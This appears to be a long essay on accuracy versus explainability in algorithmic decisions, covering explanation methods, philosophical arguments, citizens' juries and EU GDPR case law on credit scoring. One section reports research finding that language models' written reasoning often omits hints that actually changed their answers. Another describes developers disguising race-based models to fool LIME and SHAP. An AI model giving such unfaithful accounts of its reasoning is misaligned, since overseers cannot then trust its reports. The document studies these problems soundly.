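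Counterfactuals are no more stable. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual in a German credit dataset with twenty facts per person. When they used a boosted ensemble to generate several for a typical applicant, fewer than half also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision. An applicant who spends a year following the lender's advice could therefore still be refused if the lender has replaced its model in the meantime.

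### Explanations from someone with an interest in the answer

These failures can happen by accident, but Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can also produce them on purpose. They built models that decided purely on race, using data on reoffending and on violent crime, and one that decided purely on sex, using German credit records. They disguised the models so that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not list race or sex as important for any of the people in the test data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for explanations that show which parts of an input mattered. For any classifier, it is possible to construct another that behaves identically on the data but has arbitrarily altered explanations. Researchers have responded with more robust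 methods, such as *SHLIME* (2025), and an auditor who already suspects a particular distortion can look for it directly, but the applicant can neither apply those methods nor check for the distortion.

In an interview for AlgorithmWatch's *“Explainable AI” doesn’t work for online services*, the French researchers Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan compare the applicant to someone turned away from a nightclub. The bouncer has orders to keep out people of colour but tells them they are wearing the wrong shoes. Someone who hears only that one reason can't show that it is false.

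Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an explainer can get the explanation it wants without lying. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as an engineer debugging a model, from adversarial ones, in which the explainer and the recipient want different things. A bank that has refused a loan, for example, wants its decision to stand, and it makes at least four choices that shape the explanation: the method, the method's settings, the exact model, and the reference group. Each choice has several defensible options, so the bank can pick the explanation that suits it without breaking any rule.

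In model A, the explanation depends on the reference group. If the lender compares the applicant only with people who have also missed a payment, the base value becomes 50%, and SHAP assigns no points to the missed payment and all 20 to the new job. Both versions are correct SHAP explanations of the same refusal. A regulator could narrow the lender's options by fixing the method and the reference group in advance. But Bordt and colleagues point out that the lender would still choose the model, and equally accurate models can yield different explanations.

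Having an independent examiner check the explanations doesn't solve the problem either. The examiner has to run cases through the model to find out whether an explanation is related to it, and an examiner who can do that can test the model for discrimination directly, without relying on the bank's explanations. Bordt and colleagues conclude that if a society doesn't trust the deployer with this much discretion, it should forbid black boxes for that decision and require interpretable models. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this.

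The argument is strongest where the two sides' interests are opposed. A bank loses money when it turns away someone who would have repaid, so it has some reason to find its mistakes, but it has much less reason to reveal that its model disadvantages women. The argument about examiners applies only to people who can query the model. An ordinary applicant can't, so the explanation may be the only information they have.

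### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Even an accurate explanation may be of little use to someone who wants a decision overturned. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) studied counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, a method that finds a rule sufficient to fix the model's output for similar cases. They conclude that an explanation that clashes with common sense reveals at most an error on some case similar to the applicant's, and that the decision about the applicant may still be correct.

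The main example comes from the German credit records. A large decision tree rejected an applicant who had asked for a loan of 1,344, but it would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for 38 more shouldn't turn a bad risk into a good one, so the model must be wrong about at least one of the two requests, and the explanation doesn't show which. The mistake may be the approval at 1,382, in which case the refusal was right.

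Freiesleben and colleagues prove the point with a simple example. Each applicant has a score between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and the lender should approve everyone who scores 0.5 or more. A faulty model approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant with a score of 0.2 is told, truthfully, that a slightly higher score would have meant approval. The model is badly wrong about people just above 0.25, but its refusal of this applicant was correct.

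They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal:

- The applicant's data were wrong, and the model approves the loan once someone corrects them.
- The applicant has relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job.
- Other models, built in the same way and equally accurate, disagree about the applicant.

The last of these draws on the Rashomon effect. If 60 of 100 equally good models refuse an applicant and 40 approve, at least 40 are wrong, whatever the right answer is. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the chance that the lender's model is wrong about the person. But the bound applies to a model drawn at random, before anyone knows what it decided. It doesn't mean that a particular refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is correct, all 60 models that refused are right. The split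 still shows that the decision depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of model, which is a good reason for a person to review the case.

A lender using a black box can still provide all of this evidence. It can show applicants their data, rerun the model on a corrected file, accept new documents and report how often similar models disagree. If the purpose of explanation is to correct mistakes, these procedures may achieve more than switching to the scorecard, and they avoid its 100 extra errors. But they cost money, and the lender has to be willing to provide them.

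A counterfactual can be enough to support a complaint that a decision was discriminatory, a kind of complaint that Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a rejected job applicant who would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The second counterfactual gives him grounds to demand a review, even though the first describes a smaller change. An employer allowed to choose which one to disclose will prefer the first.

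### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write out reasons for its answer, and many newer models reason at length in writing before they answer. The model generates this text the same way it generates any other, so the text may leave out what actually determined the answer. Researchers therefore test written reasoning much as they test other black boxes, by changing the input and seeing how the output changes.

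In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had changed it.

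Results depend heavily on the test. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), used no hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, separately asked the reverse question, and looked for models that consistently argued for the same answer to both. This happened in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out most of the hints that had swayed it on the other test, which shows that a model's stated reasons can be consistent but incomplete.

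These percentages describe models released in 2024 and early 2025 and may not hold for the much stronger ones in use at the end of 2026, but the method of testing still applies. An employer that uses a language model to shortlist applicants can test whether age plays a part by changing only the dates on a CV and seeing whether the recommendation changes. A sensible paragraph from the model about an applicant's skills doesn't prove that age played no part. Written reasoning is likely to be more informative when the model needs the intermediate steps to get the answer, as in a long calculation, than when it makes a quick overall judgement about a person.

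### What an imperfect explanation is good for

Defenders of post hoc explanations can accept most of these findings and still argue that the methods are useful. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, without claiming that they reveal a model's inner logic. The EU's highest court has since hinted that such information may be a suitable explanation. Counterfactuals also have an advantage over the other methods because anyone with access to the model can check them. If the model approves the altered file, the counterfactual is true, however complicated the model is.

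The most defensible use of after-the-fact explanations is telling someone what to change. A counterfactual would show the applicant facing model A that fixing either problem is enough, which SHAP's two equal shares don't reveal. The advice must also be possible to follow, but Huang and Grote note that counterfactuals often treat inputs as independent, even though a change in income, for example, usually affects savings too. They also point out that the facts people can change, such as work experience, are mostly different from those an employer may not consider, such as race or age. A single counterfactual will therefore rarely help both someone who wants to improve their chances and someone who suspects discrimination.

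Huang and Grote propose letting applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. The company would then no longer choose the explanation. The number has to be limited because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. Some errors can be found without questioning the model. In another of their examples, a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's debts relative to her income. A counterfactual might happen to reveal this, but the bank would find the error more reliably by asking her to check the record.

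Financial supervisors have taken a similar view of SHAP and LIME. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that would let insurers use complex systems if they also use such tools and recognise their limits. The guidance suggests considering a simpler model where the risks are high or the tools are inadequate. Lenders can also use the tools to draft the short reasons they give to refused applicants, and hospitals can show the explanations to doctors, but separate tests are needed to show whether applicants and doctors then make better decisions.

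Limited questions work less well for proving that a trait played no part in a decision. Huang and Grote describe a model that rejects a non-white woman and would still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were both. Checking each trait separately would miss the effect of race and sex together. Checking every combination of ten yes-or-no traits would take 1,023 tests per applicant. A reader of the lender's scorecard can see at once whether race or sex earns points, although a postcode may still stand in for race.

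## When an explanation is worth a less accurate system

Suppose the lender has searched thoroughly, and its scorecard still misjudges 100 more applicants than the black box. Philosophers disagree about whether explanations are worth those mistakes. Some hold that accuracy nearly always matters more, at least in medicine, while others hold that institutions owe people reasons even if giving them makes decisions less accurate.

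### Whether proven accuracy is enough

In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that doctors should not give up diagnostic accuracy to get a model they can understand. His argument has five steps:

1. Medicine's knowledge of causes is patchy, so doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.
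2. Careful testing in patients justifies such treatments, and a plausible theory is a poor substitute. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until trials proved them wrong.
3. Researchers can test a black box in the same way, by checking its diagnoses.
4. A less accurate system misses more disease and sends more healthy people for needless tests.
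5. So where causes are poorly understood, nobody should put explainability ahead of accuracy without firm evidence that patients gain something else in return.

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

Rich Caruana and colleagues compared models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was the most accurate, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Their death rate was lower because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

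London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, which is all its data allowed it to predict. Using it for a different question would be a mistake, and hospitals can avoid this by using a system only for the exact decision it was tested on. That is good advice, but a test on past records would not have exposed the danger, because the network's predictions fitted those records well. A trial could have exposed it only by changing how hospitals treated real patients, whereas someone reading the simpler model could notice it beforehand.

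The argument also applies less clearly outside medicine. London limits it to fields where causes are poorly understood, and expects structural engineers, for example, to explain their decisions. Lending may meet that condition, since no theory of loan default is as reliable as an engineer's theory of bridges. But a patient and a hospital both want the right diagnosis, while a bank may test its model by how much money it loses. A good result on that test gives a refused applicant little reason to accept the decision.

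### Accurate systems in human hands

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) accepts for the sake of argument London and others' view that only results matter. He objects that an accurate system still does not guarantee accurate decisions, because in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision and can ignore a good system or follow a bad one.

In the experiments that Buijsman reviews, people relied on AI systems both too little and too much. In one, by Schemmer and others, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. Without help they were right only about 55% of the time, yet they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the system. In another, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters whose AI system was 85% accurate did worse than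 those whose system was 75% accurate, because they put in less effort and followed it too readily.

The same thing could reverse the lender's choice. Suppose loan officers review every decision. They can see how the scorecard's points added up, so they correct 200 of its 1,600 mistakes and wrongly overturn 50 good decisions, which leaves 1,450 mistakes. The black box gives them only a score. They correct 80 of its 1,500 mistakes and wrongly overturn 80 good decisions, so the total stays at 1,500. The lender would then make 50 fewer mistakes with the scorecard, even though the scorecard is less accurate on its own.

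It is uncertain whether explanations help people this much. Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds, such as lists of important inputs and counterfactuals, have done little or nothing to improve people's decisions in experiments. He thinks this is because they don't help people understand the system, since people who see them are no better at predicting what it will do next. Explanations designed to make an answer easy to check have worked better in a few studies. In a study by Nicolas Spatola, people solved puzzles with a chatbot whose accuracy later dropped. Those who had received only answers kept relying on it as much as before, and explanations seemed to reduce that risk. The recruiters' experiment varied only the system's accuracy, so it shows that a better system can lead to worse decisions, but not that an explanation would have prevented this. Clinical trials of explanations test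 this more directly in medicine.

London can answer much of this objection. He wanted trials that compare a system with standard care and measure outcomes that matter to patients, and such trials would pick up doctors' mistakes in using it. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system still gives better results once people are using it, there is no outcome-based argument against it. The long run remains in dispute. Buijsman argues that reasons improve a system over years, because they help people contest wrong decisions and help developers fix the faults behind them. A short trial could miss this improvement.

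### Whether people explain themselves any better

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) make a related argument about decisions of all kinds in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They agree that transparency matters, but they review evidence that human decision-making is often opaque too, and they worry that critics overestimate how transparent people are and therefore expect too much of algorithms. Hill rejects the argument in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. As Hill states it, the premises are that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

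The first premise is partly true. A loan officer who distrusts an applicant may not know why, and may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with the distrust. But a manager can question the officer and judge whether the stated reason is a good one. Buijsman adds that people's explanations, though imperfect, are ones that others can assess when deciding whether to agree. The mistakes of opaque systems can also be harder to foresee. He cites Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway.

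The second premise is weaker, because two equally opaque decision-makers may still call for different treatment. Fifty loan officers have different prejudices, which partly cancel out, while a single model repeats the same fault on all 10,000 applicants. A lender can also replace an opaque model with a scorecard, but it can't make an officer's reasoning easier to inspect in the same way. If a lender can get more transparency with little loss of accuracy, it shouldn't be refused just because people can't offer it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

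The people who build and use such systems disagree about this as well. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), held three discussions with them in 2019. The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) records that some participants thought an AI system should explain itself much as a person would. Others thought AI should do better, because people tend to give explanations that make themselves look good.

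The double-standard argument works best against a rule demanding a complete account of a model's inner workings, since no loan officer could fully explain their own thinking either. It doesn't excuse a lender from giving the ordinary reasons an officer would have had to give.

### What institutions owe the person affected

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanations for reasons other than improving decisions. People have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means being able to put their case to those who decide about them and to plan their lives around the rules. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people cannot simply leave, such as a tax office or, for most adults, the job market. Opaque decisions threaten it because people can't plan around rules they don't know or object to reasons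 they never hear. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to explanations of the rules and of what justifies them, because these explanations are necessary to protect the interest and the burden of providing them is tolerable.

The last premise depends on how much accuracy is lost. If the lender must give up one point of accuracy so that every refused applicant can learn the rule, 100 more people get the wrong decision. Many people would find that tolerable, but they might not if the loss were ten points or the decision were about cancer treatment. So the argument makes it harder to dismiss explanations as a luxury, but we still need to find out how much accuracy we lose by requiring them.

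Several philosophers doubt that there is a right to an explanation or that anyone could satisfy it. *No right to an explanation* denies that the right exists in most cases. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that the required explanations are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. That objection is stronger for deep networks than for decisions where a scorecard would be enough, because the scorecard is itself the decision rule.

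Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that fairness, planning and the ability to contest a decision depend less on knowing how an algorithm reached its decision than on understanding why the decision is correct. A lender might justify a refusal by showing that most people with the applicant's debts and income default, without describing its model. The applicant could then dispute the figures. But the lender could give the same justification even if its model had based the refusal on something else, such as a postcode. A justification can therefore show that a decision was reasonable without showing that the lender treated the applicant like everyone else.

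Changing what an AI system does can sometimes avoid the choice between accuracy and explainability. Buijsman describes a health insurer whose system pays out claims automatically if they score high enough. An employee examines all the others without AI assistance, so every refusal comes from a person who can explain it. He also describes a system for sepsis that suggests which tests to run next and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor, who can explain it using the test results. Both cases benefit from the black box's accuracy without anyone having to explain the black box to a person who has lost out. Blackman's 2025 review of the medical debate similarly finds the case against black boxes compelling when they act autonomously, but not for all medical AI that lacks explainability.

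The insurer's method works only if there is enough money to pay every valid claim. An employer with ten vacancies can't use it, because each candidate the system automatically accepts takes a place from someone else, who may want to know why.

### Diagnosis and scarce resources

That difference is central to *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, in which Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) put accuracy first for diagnosis and treatment. Many doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the trial results, because they trust the regulator that approved the drugs and the experts who scrutinise them. Babic and colleagues think medical AI can earn trust in the same way. One of their examples is a neural network that reads heart recordings and detects more than 15 kinds of irregular rhythm. They advise regulators to require good clinical trials of such systems, at least when the risk is high,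 rather than post hoc explanations, which they think give doctors a false sense of understanding.

They take the opposite view of rationing. In their example, a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predictions of kidney damage to decide who is eligible. They would use an interpretable model from the start, even a less accurate one, and they call the lost accuracy "the price we pay for procedural fairness". Later tests can often show whether a diagnosis was right, but they can't show whether a rule for sharing out machines was fair, because the rule also involves a judgement about who should come first. The patients who miss out have a reason to want to see the rule.

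This division has two problems. First, accuracy can matter for fairness in rationing too, because giving a machine to the wrong patient keeps it from someone else who needed it. Second, a hospital may be able to publish the rule without making the prediction explainable. It could announce that machines go to the patients with the most kidney damage, then use a black box to estimate the damage. Patients would know the principle and could argue about it, but they couldn't check how the hospital had applied it to them.

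### What two citizens' juries chose

These arguments don't settle how much weight accuracy and explanations should get, and one way to find out is to ask the public. In 2019 the ICO and a patient-safety research centre in Manchester commissioned two citizens' juries, in which ordinary people hear evidence on a policy question for several days and then vote. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*.

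The organisers chose 36 jurors from 451 applicants to roughly match the population of England in age, sex, ethnicity and education. They also matched the jurors to a national survey on automated decisions, and 23 of the 36 said at the start that they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions. Each juror received £500. According to the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that helped to run the juries, 18 people met in Coventry from 18 to 22 February, and another 18 followed the same programme in Manchester the next week. Both groups heard one expert argue for accuracy, another argue for explanations, and neutral accounts of the technology and the law. They then considered four situations: diagnosing a stroke, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding which offenders could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of facing prosecution.

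In each situation they chose between three imaginary systems:

- System A, a set of rules written with experts, was 75% accurate, which was worse than a human expert. Anyone could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
- System B, a random forest, was 85% accurate, about as good as a human expert. It could show which facts mattered but not how they mattered.
- System C, a deep neural network, was 95% accurate, better than a human expert, and gave no explanation.

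These were the votes, with the number of jurors who thought it very or fairly important for the person affected to receive an explanation:

| | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (75%, full explanation) | 0 (0%) | 1 (3%) | 7 (19%) | 15 (42%) |
| System B (85%, partial explanation) | 5 (14%) | 2 (6%) | 20 (56%) | 13 (36%) |
| System C (95%, no explanation) | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 (25%) | 8 (22%) |
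| Explanation important | 10 (28%) | 13 (36%) | 24 (67%) | 26 (72%) |

For strokes, jurors wanted a fast and correct diagnosis, and several thought an explanation could come later. For recruitment, they saw less need for accuracy because there may be no single best person for a job, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. They argued most passionately about criminal justice, where they thought explanations could help offenders change and could reveal bias. According to the ICO, no juror wanted explanations in every context. Only one thought AI systems should explain decisions that people would not normally explain, so the jurors largely agreed with Zerilli and colleagues on this point.

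The stroke vote fits the position of Babic and colleagues, but the kidney vote conflicts with it. Kidneys are scarce, and every match passes over another patient, yet the opaque system won by a wider margin than it did for strokes. Jurors thought poor matches would waste kidneys that could have saved other patients, and one called system C the fairest because its matches depended only on whether the organ was suitable.

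The jurors may also have been thinking mainly about the patients who would receive a kidney. One Coventry juror said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." A patient who has waited for years and sees the kidney go to someone else might want to know more. A few jurors considered the people passed over. One warned that the data would favour patients already in better health, because doctors have little information about how sicker people would do with a transplant.

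Babic and colleagues were also making a claim about fairness, which a vote alone cannot refute. But the vote shows that well-informed people may see allocating a scarce resource as a technical problem, especially when a bad match would help nobody.

### How far the preferences hold

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, gave 468 people online much the same choice, again with accuracy levels of 75%, 85% and 95%. Each participant acted as a deployer choosing a system for one of four uses: predicting an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring loan applications, or selecting offenders for rehabilitation. Half saw error rates (25%, 15% and 5%) instead of accuracy rates. The researchers also told about half that they alone were responsible for the choice and would have to justify it.

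What the system was used for affected people's choices, as it had for the juries. In medicine, the odds of favouring a more accurate system were about 1.9 times those in hiring or lending and about 1.7 times those in criminal justice. Describing accuracy as an error rate did not significantly change which system people chose, but it made them trust the chosen system less. Being responsible for the choice seemed to make people favour accuracy, but this result depended on whether the analysis included participants who had failed an attention check, so Hunsicker and colleagues drew no conclusion from it.

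The online participants were much less likely than the jurors to choose accuracy in medicine. The published coefficients imply that about 43% of them chose the opaque system for the eye disease and about 29% for hiring and lending, while 86% of jurors chose it for strokes. Differences between the studies could explain much of this gap. A stroke needs treatment within hours, while a prediction about eye disease leaves time for questions. The jurors also had five days and expert witnesses, while the online participants took about seven minutes. Context, wording and responsibility together explained only about 4% of the variation in the online participants' choices. Those inclined to trust automated systems tended to choose accuracy, and those who like to explore how technology works tended to choose transparency.

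Professionals may want something different. In a survey of 170 physicians that van der Veer and colleagues cite, 88% preferred explainable AI. But the physicians were not asked to give up any accuracy for it, so their answers don't show that they would disagree with the jurors about that trade-off.

### What such votes can settle

The organisers made up the accuracy figures to give jurors a clear choice. System A was 20 points less accurate than system C, a much larger gap than the one to five points in the benchmarks described earlier. A juror who chose system C for strokes valued a partial explanation less than 10 points of accuracy, but might still have given up one point for it. A juror who chose system A for criminal justice was apparently willing to give up 20 points, and would presumably give up two. The votes are therefore better evidence that many people value explanations in criminal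 justice than that people don't value them in medicine.

Even the criminal justice vote may have another cause, because some jurors seem not to have believed the accuracy figures. One doubted that AI could detect something as abstract as the potential to reoffend, and another thought accuracy mattered less because the data were so subjective. If jurors thought system C's 95% accuracy figure was meaningless, they gave up little by choosing system A.

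The juries were too small for the percentages to be precise estimates of public opinion. The 25% for recruitment and the 22% for criminal justice differ by one person. If the jurors had been a random sample voting independently, the 25% would be compatible with anything from about 14% to 41% of the public. The gap between medicine and the other uses is too large to be explained by this kind of chance variation. But jurors discuss the question together, so one persuasive person can move several votes. On recruitment, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose system B, although both juries had heard the same evidence.

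The evidence jurors hear can also influence them. In the medical cases, the witnesses were a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supports people after strokes. In the other two cases, they were people who would use the system, such as recruitment staff, and no rejected applicant or offender spoke. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, interprets the results as signs of ambivalence and suggests that other measures and forms of explanation could have led to different findings.

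The ICO acknowledges that the questions may have led jurors to think like the majority, for whom the decision is correct. Some practitioners doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so easily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis. But the possibility of a wrong diagnosis is also a reason to favour accuracy, since system C would misjudge 500 people in 10,000 and system A would misjudge 2,500. Someone who doesn't yet know whether they will be misjudged has to weigh a 5% chance of an unexplained mistake against a 25% chance of an explained one. It would have helped the jurors to know how often explanations get mistakes corrected, but they had no figures on this.

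### Whether the public should decide or advise

van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a general right to an explanation of every AI decision may go against people's preferences and interests, and that policymakers should consider separate rules for each field. The votes support different rules for different fields. They are weaker evidence against a general right, because jurors chose between systems and did not vote on what a patient may ask for afterwards. Someone can want the hospital to use the most accurate system and still want to know who tested it and what data it used. The ICO makes a similar point: people who don't want the reasoning behind a decision may still want evidence that the system is safe.

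The best argument for letting the public decide how to weigh accuracy against explainability is that nobody else has a better claim to. A statistician can measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using a simpler model, but has no special knowledge of how much an explanation is worth to a patient. Developers save money if nobody asks for explanations, and professionals may care about their own liability. Citizens' juries suit questions like this, where the disagreement is mainly about values and people need time to understand the facts.

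However, a binding vote would create two problems. First, whoever writes the scenario would greatly influence the result. A jury may choose the black box if told that the accuracy loss is 20 points but the scorecard if told that it is two, so a company could win the vote by exaggerating the loss. Second, the majority may never need an explanation. If Vredenburgh is right, a refused applicant has a claim to reasons that other people's preferences alone cannot override. Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that power over people must be open to public knowledge and challenge. A single vote for an opaque system would not meet that condition, because people would lack the information to challenge the system later.

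For these reasons the public should advise on how to weigh accuracy against explainability, and an accountable body should decide and publish its reasons if it departs from the advice. RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* reports a similar view from another British exercise, the charity's own citizens' juries. Participants worried about unexplained hiring decisions and wanted an outside auditing body to set and enforce guidelines for employers.

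A jury's advice would be more useful if the questions named specific losses of accuracy. A jury on lending could be told the measured loss and also vote on several others, such as one, five and ten percentage points. It could hear from people who were wrongly refused loans and from people who got into debt because a lender wrongly approved them. The regulator would learn roughly how much accuracy the jurors would give up for an explanation, and could reuse the answer when better models changed the size of the loss.

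## What EU data protection law requires

EU law already requires many organisations to explain automated decisions, mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to most organisations that handle information about people in the EU. It gives people a right to information about how such decisions were made, but it does not specify how much accuracy an organisation should give up for an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has clarified this right in two cases about credit scores.

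### When the duty applies

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding introduction, gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting without any human involvement. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A contract is not enough when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, and the organisation then generally needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

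The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by buying a score from elsewhere and having their own staff sign the refusal. A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. When OQ asked how it had worked out the score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms, kept the details secret, and said that its customers took the decisions. The court held instead that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The law firm Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023) explains that the CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether national law provided an exception.

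Deployers can still avoid Article 22 by having people make the decisions, but it is unclear how much those people must do. In the earlier example, loan officers who saw only the black box's score changed 160 of its 10,000 decisions. That lender plainly relies on the score. But the court set no threshold, and its case involved a score that one company passed to another, not a bank's staff reviewing the bank's own model. Lenders whose officers weigh each application for themselves are probably outside Article 22, as are hospitals whose doctors treat a model's output as one piece of evidence among several. They owe less explanation under the GDPR, although Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation that does not depend on full automation.

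A lender with an opaque model can therefore either explain its decisions or pay people to make them. If those people mostly follow the model's score, applicants may get neither a careful human decision nor an explanation.

### Who owes the explanation

The duty falls on the "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. In loan and job decisions, this is normally the deployer. When a credit agency produces the score, the agency is a controller too. The CJEU's practical reason for making it answerable was that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not demand an explanation from the agency, and the lender usually wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

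A developer that sells a model and never handles the applicants' data has no duty to them under these articles. A lender that buys the model must therefore explain something it did not build and, like many firms in the British survey mentioned earlier, may only partly understand. The lender can protect itself by refusing to buy unless the developer supplies the information needed for those explanations. This gives developers a commercial reason to build models that their customers can explain, even though the law places the duty on the customers.

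### What the deployer must explain

Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to tell people about automated decisions when obtaining their data, and Article 15(1)(h) requires controllers to tell them again on request. All three articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for the person. Article 12(1) adds that the information must be concise, easy to understand and in plain language.

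Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Sceptics noted that the word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71, and they read the binding articles as requiring a general description of the system, not reasons for individual decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU rejected this reading, holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the decision-making mechanism and its result.

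The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company replied that its method was a trade secret and that it had told her enough. It had said that it gave certain socio-demographic facts about her equal weight, and had disclosed a score that suggested her credit was very good. In October 2019 a federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK went to another court.

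That court appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what the company should hand over:

- the data about CK that it had used, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the formula had assigned to each fact about her
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted her to receive the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the answer.

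The CJEU set a less technical standard than this list. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court reasoned that the right exists to let people contest a decision, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons for it. Someone who receives the 2,000 weights of a neural network still does not know what to dispute. The court also held that a model's complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining it.

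For a credit profile like CK's, the court suggested that the Vienna court might accept as sufficient a statement of how far different data about her would have changed the result. This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, which a lender can produce without knowing how its model works inside. The applicant refused by model A, for example, could receive a letter saying that the lender had looked at payment history and time in the current job, and that it would have approved the loan if the payment history had been better or the time in the job longer. The letter would name the data, describe the rule truthfully and give the applicant something to dispute.

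But the court only suggested what a national judge could find. It did not approve counterfactuals for every kind of decision. It also did not say which one to disclose when there are many, so a company can still pick the one that suits it.

The words "actually applied" also mean that the explanation must describe how the real decision was made. CK was refused on the basis of an unfavourable assessment, although her score had looked good. The court held that the company must explain how it reached the result of that assessment. An explanation of a different calculation would fail this test, even if it were plausible, short and clear.

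### Trade secrets and who judges the explanation

A company cannot refuse access just by declaring its method a trade secret. Under the CJEU's ruling, it must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or the court, which must weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access and decide case by case how much the person may see. The CJEU found that an Austrian rule was incompatible with the GDPR because it ruled out access, as a general rule, wherever access would endanger a business secret.

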